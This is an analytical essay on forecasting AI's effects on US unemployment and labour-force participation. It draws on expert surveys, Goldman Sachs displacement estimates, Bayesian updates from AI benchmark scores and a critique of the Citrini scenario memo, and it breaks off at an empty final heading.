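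The abstract of Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), posted on Marginal Revolution, describes a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. If machines can do every task that people can, wages collapse. Korinek's later review with Phil Trammell, *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, is less definite about full automation. It would greatly raise output but sharply cut workers' share of it, so their total pay could rise or fall.

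People might also keep some tasks because customers want a person to do them. Korinek's slides list religious practice, sport, art and human connection, along with oversight of AI. Such work would support high wages if rich customers wanted a lot of it. Nobody knows how many people it could employ.

Falling wages would eventually cause joblessness as well. Employers would lose money by hiring people whose work was worth less than the minimum wage, and few people would take a job that paid less than benefits or the cost of commuting. Many would stop looking for work, and the official unemployment rate doesn't count them, so it could be quite low even if most people had no work worth taking.

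## Putting probabilities on the scenarios

Korinek and colleagues' model puts unemployment at 3.9, 4.6 or 11.9 percent at the start of 2030, depending on the scenario, and they don't say how likely each one is. Turning scenarios into a forecast takes two estimates: how capable AI will be by then, and what each level of capability would do to jobs. As long as the levels cover every possibility and don't overlap, the chance of any outcome is

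P(outcome) = P(slow) × P(outcome if slow) + P(moderate) × P(outcome if moderate) + P(rapid) × P(outcome if rapid),

where slow, moderate and rapid describe AI progress.

Estimating AI's capabilities and employers' responses separately is more useful than guessing the unemployment rate directly, because the two estimates need different knowledge. People who build AI systems should know more about the first, and labour economists more about the second. The evidence also arrives at different speeds, since new models come out every few weeks and employers take years to reorganise. When one person forecasts 5 percent unemployment and another 12, separate estimates show whether they disagree about the technology or about employers.

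The second estimate, however, asks people to imagine a world that most of them don't expect, so their answers are probably less reliable than those about the world they do expect.

### The 2026 expert survey

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is the most thorough attempt at a two-stage forecast. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the American public and 38 "superforecasters". The superforecasters have unusually good records, and most qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent in at least one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

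Respondents took eight hours on average, and the specialists earned $100 an hour. Everyone saw historical data for each question and the exact rules for settling it, and wrote down their reasons. Karger and colleagues followed up with people whose numbers were inconsistent. They gave prizes for the best explanations but not for accuracy, which would have meant waiting until 2030 or 2050.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 specialists to take their survey, but only about 3 percent finished it. The economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two of the 69 came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The team corrected for experience and continent by giving some answers more weight, which made little difference to the growth forecasts but made the participation forecasts more extreme.

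### The first stage: what AI will be able to do

Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI is a useful assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
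- Rapid: AI outdoes people at most mental and physical tasks. It beats every freelance software engineer, paralegal, clerical worker and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability, but nobody had to be using it. A world with rapid progress and almost no adoption would therefore still be "rapid". Respondents were estimating which description a panel of experts would pick as the closest match overall.

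| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

On average, the AI specialists put a 62 percent probability on moderate or rapid progress, and the economists put 61 percent. The economists disagreed a lot among themselves. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. For slow progress, the middle half of their estimates ran from 16.8 to 60 percent.

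The 14 percent figure is the probability that very capable machines will be developed. It is easy to misquote as the probability of mass unemployment, which also depends on the second stage.

### The second stage: what would follow

These are the economists' median forecasts, first with everything considered and then on the assumption that each scenario comes true:

| | All things considered | If slow | If moderate | If rapid |
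|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment rate, 2050 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Unemployment at ages 20 to 24, 2030 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
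| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 10.1% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |

If AI can do most things better than people by 2030, the typical economist expects unemployment of 6 percent. That is two points above the November 2026 rate and about half the rate in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. AI specialists were more pessimistic about the long run, forecasting 8 percent in 2050 if progress is rapid.

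The economists' written reasons explain most of this. They expect firms to adopt AI slowly and unevenly, as they did electricity, cars and personal computers, and they expect shortages of power, chips and data centres. They also put a lot of weight on how stable these statistics have been. Even in the rapid scenario they think white-collar jobs will keep a steady 20 or 21 percent of the labour force through 2050, while care and service jobs grow and blue-collar work shrinks to 8 percent. That is hard to square with Amodei's warning about office jobs. (Superforecasters expect the white-collar share to fall to 16 percent by 2050 if progress is rapid.)

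Slow adoption can't be the whole explanation. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect AI to assist with 24 percent of work hours by 2030. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does or assists with 30 percent of all work. These measures differ because people spend no hours on tasks that AI does alone. But if usage is roughly similar and unemployment differs by six points, the economists must also expect AI to assist workers more than it replaces them, or displaced workers to find new jobs quickly.

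Participation changes more than unemployment. Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs by 2050 if progress is rapid. They subtract participation in the rapid scenario (55.0 percent) from participation in the slow one (59.2 percent) and multiply the difference by 270 million adults, which gives about 11 million, rounded down to 10 million. This treats the whole decline in the slow scenario as unrelated to AI, with ageing as the main cause. But the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which allows for ageing, projects participation of about 62 percent in the late 2040s. Either the economists are more pessimistic than the CBO about something other than AI, or their slow scenario already includes some of the effect of AI and 10 million is too low.

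Karger and colleagues call the 55 percent figure large but within historical experience, comparing it to the years before most women took paid jobs. That description is generous, because the monthly series has never fallen below 58 percent since it began in 1948.

Medians also conceal how wide the range is. Each respondent gave a 10th and a 90th percentile as well as a best guess, and Karger and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three numbers and mixed the curves together. In the economists' mixture for the rapid scenario, 14.3 percent of the probability is on participation below 45 percent in 2050. At today's population, that would mean about 45 million fewer people working or looking for work. Multiplying by the chance of rapid progress gives

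0.14 × 0.143 = 2.0 percent,

or about one chance in fifty, before counting any that comes from slower progress.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers ran the survey with the Chicago Fed, gives a typical economist's 80 percent interval for participation in that case as 45.5 to 61 percent. The mixture's range is a bit wider, from about 45 to 65 percent, because it includes the disagreement between economists as well as each one's own uncertainty.

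### Combining the two

The average probabilities and the median unemployment forecasts for 2030 combine as follows:

0.386 × 5 + 0.474 × 5 + 0.14 × 6 = 5.14 percent.

This is very close to the economists' overall forecast of 5.0 percent, so their answers are at least consistent. It is also a percentage point higher than today's rate, but the economists expected 5 percent even if AI progress is slow, so little of that rise is due to AI.

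The 5.14 is only approximate, because means combine in this way and medians don't. Suppose unemployment in 2030 is certain to be 5 percent unless progress is rapid. If it is rapid, there is a 40 percent chance of 5 percent unemployment, a 20 percent chance of 6 and a 40 percent chance of 15. The median for the rapid case is 6, as in the survey, and the sum above still gives 5.14. But the mean for the rapid case is 9.2, so the true overall mean is

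0.86 × 5 + 0.14 × 9.2 = 5.6 percent,

and the true overall median is 5. The 5.14 is neither of them. When the bad outcomes are a long way from the median, a sum of medians mostly leaves them out.

Another, smaller problem is that the calculation multiplies the average economist's probability by the median economist's forecast, and these may come from different people. If the economists who think rapid progress is likely are also the ones who expect it to eliminate many jobs, the combined figure should be higher.

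Taken at face value, the sum implies that raising the probability of rapid progress by ten percentage points adds only 0.1 points to forecast unemployment, and that the forecast would be 6 percent even if rapid progress were certain. Oddly, on the economists' view, news about AI should then hardly change anyone's unemployment forecast for 2030.

### What the experts disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham collected published predictions into a single table and came to a different view of where the uncertainty lies. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) concludes that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this account, most forecasters would agree on what a given AI system would do to the economy, including how fast firms would adopt it, but they disagree about whether such a system is coming. If that is right, arguments about mass unemployment are really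 arguments about AI progress, and economists have little to add to them.

Karger and colleagues tested this with their own data. Imagine picking one of their economists at random and then drawing an unemployment rate for 2030 at random from that person's forecast. Repeated many times, the draws would vary, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Write Y for the unemployment rate, R for whether progress is rapid, and I for which economist it was. The variance (the standard deviation squared) is then

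Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + Var(E[Y | R]).

The first term is the doubt that each economist has within a scenario, the second is the disagreement between economists within a scenario, and the third comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. The third term splits again, into each economist's own doubt about the scenarios and the disagreement between economists over how likely they are. These are the economists' results:

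| Source of the variation | Unemployment, 2030 | Unemployment, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what would happen even in a known scenario | 81.0% | 73.7% | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about what would happen in the same scenario | 15.3% | 25.3% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will come true | 3.4% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

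For this purpose Karger and colleagues merged slow and moderate progress into one scenario. They inferred each person's forecast for the combined scenario from that person's other answers and dropped anyone whose inferred forecast was impossible. For unemployment in 2030, this excluded a little under a tenth of the economists.

Cunningham's claim is about disagreement between people. For 2030 unemployment, disagreement about AI's effects is at least sixty times as large as disagreement about AI progress. Both are small compared with the first row, because most of the variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty, whichever scenario they assume.

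The method can detect disagreement about AI when that disagreement matters. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters of economic growth. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens, while B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent. Both expect about 2 percent growth otherwise. Here, 11 percent of the variance comes from their different odds on rapid progress and only 3 percent from their different views of its effect on growth.

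What distinguishes the invented pair from the real economists is mainly how much they think rapid progress would change. The contribution of disagreement about AI is roughly

(spread in people's probabilities for rapid progress)² × (gap between the scenarios)².

The published shares imply a gap in mean unemployment of about 1.4 points and a spread in probabilities of about 8 percentage points. Disagreement about how likely rapid AI is therefore contributes 0.08² × 1.4² = 0.013 to a total variance of 6.4. This disagreement adds little when economists think rapid AI would barely affect unemployment. If they all thought it would add 7 points, close to the result of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the same spread of probabilities would contribute 0.08² × 7² = 0.31. Disagreement about effects contributes about 0.98, so disagreement about the probability of rapid AI would then be roughly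 a quarter of all the disagreement.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their method. Each scenario bundles several abilities, such as coding, research and robotics, so two people who both picture "rapid progress" may have different machines in mind. The method counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics, when it is really about AI. The same happens if one person expects progress to barely reach the rapid scenario and another expects it to go far beyond. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

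They also concede that the forecasts may be too close to past values. The survey displayed the historical data prominently, and someone looking at a chart of unemployment mostly between 4 and 8 percent will tend to forecast 5 or 6. That would make the forecasts for different scenarios more alike and make disagreement about AI look less important than it is. The sample also probably left out people with the most extreme views of AI progress. Even the AI specialists typically put only a 10 percent chance on annual growth above 6.5 percent by 2030 if progress is rapid.

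The published forecasts that Cunningham compared cover a much wider range. He lists a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would add 1.5 points to annual growth, and a figure of 2.8 points from the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the spread at 0.1 to 30 points. Somebody who expects 30 is plainly picturing a different technology from somebody who expects 0.1, so Cunningham may well be right that the people who make headlines disagree about the technology. The economists in the survey differ less in what they expect from AI, and they argue mostly about economics.

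For unemployment before 2030, the survey result seems more useful, because unemployment in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario ranges from 3.1 to 15.2 percent depending only on how fast wages fall.

### Other panels and markets

A second group of experts has answered some of the same questions. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, known as LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month. In February 2026 its members answered a shortened version of the survey, which Karger and colleagues compare with their own:

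| Median answer | Their economists | LEAP economists | LEAP computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Participation in 2030, if rapid | 59.3% | 59.7% | 57.4% |
| Participation in 2050, if rapid | 55.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |

(The first group's average chance of rapid progress is 14 percent because a few high answers pull it above the median.)

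LEAP's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely as the main survey's respondents did, but the two groups had almost the same view of how it would affect participation. They may have differed on the odds because of who was on each panel or when they answered. LEAP's answers all came from February and early March 2026, while the main survey opened in October 2025, and opinions about AI may have shifted over the winter.

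The computer scientists thought rapid progress was less likely than LEAP's economists did, but they expected it to do more damage. A quarter of them forecast labour force participation of 30 percent or lower in 2050 if progress is rapid. They know more about AI than the economists do, but there is no particular reason to trust them on how labour markets adjust.

The short form left out unemployment, so LEAP offers no second opinion on the 5 and 6 percent figures.

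The Clark Center's panel of leading American economists includes the senior figures that the survey mostly missed. The Center asked them whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. Most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were uncertain by how much. Members say only how far they agree with a statement, so their answers don't provide a probability to use here. "Uncertain" could mean a 5 percent chance of mass unemployment or a 40 percent chance.

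Prediction markets put probabilities on economic outcomes. On Kalshi, an American exchange, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens, such as the unemployment rate coming in above a given level. If "above 4.2 percent" sells for 30 cents and "above 4.3 percent" for 10, the prices imply about a 20 percent chance of exactly 4.3 percent, and prices at other levels give the rest of the distribution. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, found that such prices help predict inflation. The market's average forecast for the main consumer price index had a typical error of 0.17 percentage points, half the error from assuming last month's figure would repeat. The prices also helped predict unusually high readings, even when the market's average was close to the professional consensus. A similar market for 2030 would suit this question well.

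But Angelini looked at prices from 30 days to one hour before each release. His data also include 823 unemployment contracts, which he counts but does not analyse. A contract on unemployment in 2030 would tie up traders' money for years, and few people would bother to correct a price that was a few points off, so its price would be less trustworthy than the inflation prices.

### Does forecasting skill reach as far as 2030?

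The survey includes superforecasters because they have forecast accurately before, and researchers have found that the same people keep doing well from year to year. They earned that record mostly on geopolitical questions that were settled within months. Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the survey who led much of that research, found in earlier work that experts' accuracy on political questions fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

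One thing superforecasters do well is start with the base rate and move away from it in small steps. This habit is probably right for the second stage, since participation and unemployment usually change slowly outside recessions, but it may be a handicap for the first. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave low probabilities to several test results that AI systems had achieved by 2025. AI specialists did better on those questions, though they also underestimated progress.

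So it seems reasonable to give superforecasters more weight on what happens to jobs than on what AI can do. This changes little, because their job forecasts are close to the economists'. If AI progress is rapid, superforecasters expect labor force participation of 54.6 percent in 2050, while economists expect 55.0 percent.

The median economist expected labor force participation to fall from 62.6 percent in January 2025 to 61.0 percent at the start of 2030. With a steady decline, it would have been 62.0 percent in November 2026, or 61.4 percent under the rapid scenario. The actual figure was 61.8 percent. This is a weak test of the forecasts, because about half the time between January 2025 and November 2026 had passed before the economists answered, and the Bureau's yearly population revisions can shift the participation rate by as much as the gap between the two projections.

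### What has changed since the survey closed

The survey answers are now between nine and fourteen months old, and AI has improved a great deal in that time. The most relevant measure is the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, just as the survey opened. It measures how often AI agents do real, paid freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were hired for them. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

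The index helps here because the survey's scenarios also describe freelance work. In the slow scenario, AI does half of all one-day freelance software jobs at the end of 2030. Current systems have probably reached about that level already, with four years to go. For 2030 to match the slow scenario, progress would have to nearly stop, or robotics would have to lag so badly that the judges picked "slow" anyway.

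It is less clear whether the index points to the rapid scenario. At 41 percent, the best system still fails on most projects, and the survey counts an ability only if AI is as reliable as people. The score could keep climbing quickly, since the odds of success rose 27-fold in thirteen months and another such rise would take it to about 95 percent by the end of 2027. But the projects the best system still fails are presumably the harder ones.

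A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities by judging how likely a score of around 40 percent by now would have seemed on each path at the time of the survey. The table starts from the economists' average probabilities and tries two sets of these likelihoods, a cautious one (25 percent if slow, 50 if moderate, 75 if rapid) and a stronger one (10, 40 and 80). For each, it calculates unemployment in 2030 twice, first with the economists' medians and then with the figures from Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios.

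| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unemployment, economists' effects | Unemployment, model's effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey probabilities | 39% | 47% | 14% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Cautious update | 22% | 54% | 24% | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| Stronger update | 11% | 56% | 33% | 5.3% | 6.9% |

The last column is a rough test because the model's scenarios specify adoption, pay and hiring as well as what AI can do. Matching "rapid" with "extreme" assumes that very capable AI would come with all the other extreme settings, which it might not.

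The cautious row is easier to defend. Respondents who answered in February 2026 had probably seen some of the improvement already, so a full update would count that part twice. The index also measures only work done on a computer, and it is a single test that attracts attention partly because it has moved so much. A roughly one-in-four chance of rapid progress is close to the 20 percent that LEAP's economists gave in February.

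Even the stronger update adds only 0.2 points to unemployment under the economists' estimates of the effects, but it adds 1.5 points under the model's estimates. The second stage is therefore the next thing to reconsider, and the new evidence on it is mixed. National unemployment fell over the year in which the index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent, which fits the economists' belief that AI capabilities and employment are only loosely connected in the short run. But the economists were imagining a rapid scenario that might arrive only at the end of 2030. If AI reaches that level in 2028, employers will have had two more years to act on it, and 6 percent for 2030 looks low.

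Any repeat of the exercise should give separate first-stage probabilities for mental work and for robotics, because the freelance results are strong evidence about mental work but almost none about robotics. Many respondents pictured AI that is excellent at mental work and poor at physical tasks anyway. That is close to Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which only office workers lose their jobs to AI. Karger and colleagues didn't ask about that combination separately, so there is no expert probability for it.

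## Estimating the chance of an extreme outcome

The economists' median forecast is 5 percent unemployment in 2030. A median only fixes the middle of a distribution, so the chance of 10 percent unemployment could still be anything up to one in two. To estimate the far end of the distribution, or tail, a forecaster needs some idea of how a bad outcome would come about. How quickly AI displaces people matters at least as much as the total number.

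### The same displacement at two speeds

In a note of 22 October 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs wrote that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3 percent, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Briggs started from Goldman's forecast that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent. In past data, each 1 percent of extra productivity from new technology raised the share of workers leaving their jobs by a cumulative 0.5 to 0.6 points and lowered hiring by about 0.2 points, according to *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！* (赵). Multiplying 15 by 0.6 and by 0.2 gives the 9 and 3 percent estimates.

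In August 2025 Briggs and a colleague had estimated 6 to 7 percent, with a range of 3 to 14, from the same 15 percent productivity gain. So the higher figure doesn't come from a more optimistic view of AI's effect on productivity.

Nine percent of American workers is about 15 million people. On a Goldman Sachs podcast in mid-2026, Briggs pointed out that the US economy destroys about 29 million jobs and creates about 30 million every year. Displacing 15 million people over ten years would add 1.5 million a year to the jobs destroyed, an increase of about 5 percent. Displacing them over two years would increase annual job destruction by 26 percent.

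The rule used earlier (share of the labour force displaced each year, times the average search in years) turns these two speeds into unemployment:

| | Spread over ten years | Squeezed into two |
|---|---|---|
| Workers displaced in total | 9% | 9% |
| Displaced each year | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Average search | 4.5 months | 12 months |
| Rise in unemployment | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Unemployment, starting from 4.0% | 4.3% | 8.5% |

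The 4.5-month search is a little longer than displaced workers' recent searches. A normal search takes about three months, and displaced workers take about five weeks longer, according to Goldman findings reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*. The year-long search is an assumption about what would happen if millions of people competed for the same vacancies.

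Unemployment rises thirteen times as much in the fast case. A factor of five comes from the speed and a factor of 2.7 from longer job searches. The rise is 4.5 points if everybody searches for exactly a year. If search times vary around that average, the rise after two years is about 3.9 points.

Even the fast case falls short of Amodei's 10 percent. Counting Briggs's further 3 percent from slower hiring as displacement would add 1.5 points and bring the rate to 10.0 percent, but that would partly double-count, since slow hiring is one reason for the long job searches.

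Goldman's figures for the slow case are higher than 0.3 points. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), Briggs expected displacement of 6 to 7 percent, the earlier estimate, to add 0.6 points to unemployment if spread over a decade. Under the rule, a rise that large would require job searches of about eleven months, or displacement that comes in bursts. For displacement of 9 percent, he expected unemployment to rise by less than one point in any year. All these figures leave unemployment below 5 percent.

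His historical data also provide a check on the fast case. Each 1 percent gain in productivity from technology raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 points at the peak, and the effect faded after about two years. If the full 15 percent gain came at once, unemployment would rise by 4.5 to 6 points, close to the rule's estimate. This calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, which come from much smaller gains.

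### Why a recession could do the squeezing

Briggs thinks the timing of AI job losses will follow the business cycle. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in expansions, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterward. Across industries, the effect of a productivity gain on unemployment was 0.1 to 0.2 points larger when the national rate was already rising. Briggs also found that 25 occupations that earlier technology hit hardest, including typists, travel agents and photo processors, lost an average of about 25 percent of their jobs over five years, and a further 4 percent for every point that national unemployment rose.

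Suppose a recession adds 3 points to unemployment for reasons unrelated to AI, and firms use it to achieve a third of AI's eventual productivity gain, or 5 percent. By Briggs's figures, that gain would add another 2 to 3 points in a weak economy, raising unemployment from 4 percent to 9 or 10. Firms would have to make a lot of changes in one recession, but they would need only the kind of AI Goldman already expects. The United States has had twelve recessions since 1948, so if recessions arrive at random, there is about a 40 percent chance that another will begin by May 2030.

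Displaced workers may also lose their jobs again. According to Fortune (2026), Goldman found that they tend to end up in more routine work, and firms cut routine jobs most in a downturn.

Job losses on this scale have not begun. Briggs estimated that AI was reducing job growth by 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month in mid-2026. Losing fifteen million jobs would mean losing 125,000 a month over ten years, or 625,000 a month over two. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects the current market, with little hiring or firing, to last another year.

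The present pattern also differs from the historical one. In 19 of the 25 occupations, people left or lost jobs at a faster rate after the technology arrived, by 3.8 points a year on average. Hiring rates fell in only 13, and by much less. In the American payroll data, by contrast, the gap for young workers comes from weak hiring, and separations are down. Either AI is affecting jobs differently from earlier technology or the main displacement hasn't started, and Goldman's figures aren't enough to tell which.

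### From a spread to a tail

In the expert survey, economists' pooled forecasts for unemployment in 2030 had a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, and combining their scenarios gave a centre of 5.1 percent. The chance of a rate above 10 percent then depends on the shape of the curve. The estimates below are a reconstruction that takes the spread from Karger and colleagues and assumes curves chosen to match it.

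A beta curve fits unemployment better than a normal curve because it has fixed limits and can be skewed, as unemployment is. With a mean of 5.1 percent and a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a normal curve gives a 15 percent chance of a rate below 2.5 percent, which is lower than in any month since 1948. It gives a 2.5 percent chance of a rate above 10 percent, which is (10 − 5.1) ÷ 2.5 = 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. On a beta curve with the same mean and standard deviation, the chance of a rate above 10 percent is 4.4 percent if the curve runs from 0 to 100 percent. It is 5.1 percent if the curve starts at 2 percent, to reflect that some people are always between jobs.

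| Curve with mean 5.1 and standard deviation 2.5 | Chance above 10% | Chance above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.5% | 0.004% |
| Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| Beta from 0 to 100 | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Beta from 2 to 100 | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| Two groups: 95% centred on 4.7, 5% centred on 13 | 4.8% | 0.8% |

The choice of curve doubles the chance of passing 10 percent and changes the chance of passing 15 percent about two-hundredfold. The mean and standard deviation alone allow an even wider range. A 21 percent chance of exactly 10 and a 79 percent chance of 3.8 have the same mean and standard deviation as every row of the table. That is the mathematical maximum, which follows from an inequality known as Cantelli's:

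P(at least 10) ≤ 2.5² ÷ (2.5² + 4.9²) = 21 percent.

So somebody who accepts the survey's centre and spread can still believe in a one-in-five chance of 10 percent unemployment without contradicting either.

The 5.1 also only approximates the mean, because it combines medians. If the true mean were 5.6, the normal curve would give 3.9 percent instead of 2.5. These probabilities are for the rate in 2030, and the probability that the rate reaches 10 percent at some time before then is higher. Since 1948, the average spell in double digits has lasted five months, so a slump in 2028 could easily be over by 2030. Mass displacement by AI would presumably last longer, so for AI the two probabilities should be closer together.

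A forecaster can also skip the curves and build the tail from the scenarios. Assume a 2 percent chance of double-digit unemployment in 2030 if AI progress is slow or moderate, slightly above the share of past months at that level. The rest depends on how likely rapid progress is and what would follow from it:

| Chance of 10% unemployment if progress is rapid | Rapid progress at 14% | Rapid progress at 24% |
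|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| 40% | 7.3% | 11.1% |

The 14 percent is the economists' average in the survey, and the 24 percent is a cautious update for AI's progress since then. The economists' median of 6 percent unemployment under rapid progress suggests one of the upper rows. Someone who expects rapid progress to look like Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would use the bottom row or one below it. Most defensible estimates fall between about 3 and 11 percent, and they depend more on the chance of trouble given rapid progress than on the chance of rapid progress.

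### How a good story inflates the odds

In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a memo with the fictional date of 30 June 2028. In the memo's scenario, unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak. Companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more. The laid-off workers take worse jobs and cut their spending. Software companies lose customers and default on loans from private lenders, who had raised much of the money from life insurers. By the end, people with excellent credit records are falling behind on mortgages approved on the assumption that they would keep their salaries.

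Citrini called its piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and gave no probability. Share prices fell anyway, and according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), this may have been the first market dip that self-published fiction helped cause.

Frank Flight, of the trading firm Citadel Securities, wrote a long reply, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises. Flight made three main arguments:

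- Firms adopt new technology slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. AI's ability to improve itself doesn't mean that its use will compound in the same way.
- Replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power than firms use now. That would push up its price until, for some tasks, people were cheaper.
- Higher productivity lowers prices and raises profits, and somebody spends or invests both. For demand to collapse, wages would have to collapse and the owners of AI would have to spend nothing.

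The third argument shows that lost wages stay in the economy as profits, but those profits may not reach the restaurants and shops where displaced workers used to spend, or may not reach them quickly. Flight also cited an 11 percent rise in job postings for software engineers, which was good evidence about early 2026 but is weak evidence about 2028.

Daly's *The Convergence Problem* reports blunter criticism from Paul Krugman, who compared the episode to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds* broadcast, and Noah Smith, who called the memo "just a scary story". On the other side, the analyst Paul Kedrosky pointed to the decades of flat pay in early industrial Britain. A repeat would be a serious harm, but a very different one from 10.2 percent unemployment.

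Citrini's estimate of the drop in spending looks too high. According to the memo, office workers account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending, and a 2 percent cut in their employment would reduce that spending by 3 to 4 percent. If 2 percent of office workers stopped all discretionary spending, the direct loss would be about 1.5 percent (0.02 × 75). The rest would have to come from unusually well-paid people losing their jobs, or from people who still have jobs spending less out of fear.

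The memo's scenario is also behind schedule. For October 2026 it had 5.5 million job openings and about 1.7 unemployed people for each, or about 9.4 million unemployed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 7.1 million.

The memo is persuasive partly because each event explains the next, and people tend to judge events more likely when they come with a good explanation. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a 1983 paper. In 1982 they had asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The typical answer was 0.14 percent for a suspension and 0.47 percent for an invasion and a suspension. The first probability must be at least as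 high as the second, because it covers suspensions with or without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman called the error of rating the combination as more likely the conjunction fallacy.

Citrini's story needs at least five things to happen. AI has to become able to do most office work by about 2027, firms have to respond with layoffs, the people laid off have to cut spending sharply, the losses have to spread to lenders, and governments and the Federal Reserve have to fail to stop it. Suppose each has a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it. Every step sounds likely, but together they have a probability of

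0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 17 percent.

For the whole chain to be an even bet, each step would need a probability of 87 percent.

This is an argument against only one route to 10 percent unemployment. There are others, such as the recession Briggs describes, which doesn't require a mortgage crisis. The chance of 10 percent unemployment by June 2028 includes every route, so it must be at least as high as the chance of Citrini's version, and is probably higher.

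Long chains can also make an outcome look too unlikely. A sceptic who splits the same story into ten steps and gives each 70 percent gets 3 percent. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump even odds at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination the next year. The usual mistake is to judge each step as if the earlier ones hadn't happened. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario needs six conditions. If each has a 30 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all six is 0.07 percent. But the conditions are linked, and if the first has a 30 percent chance and each of the others has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all six is 0.3 × 0.8⁵, or about 10 percent.

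### How the odds come out too small

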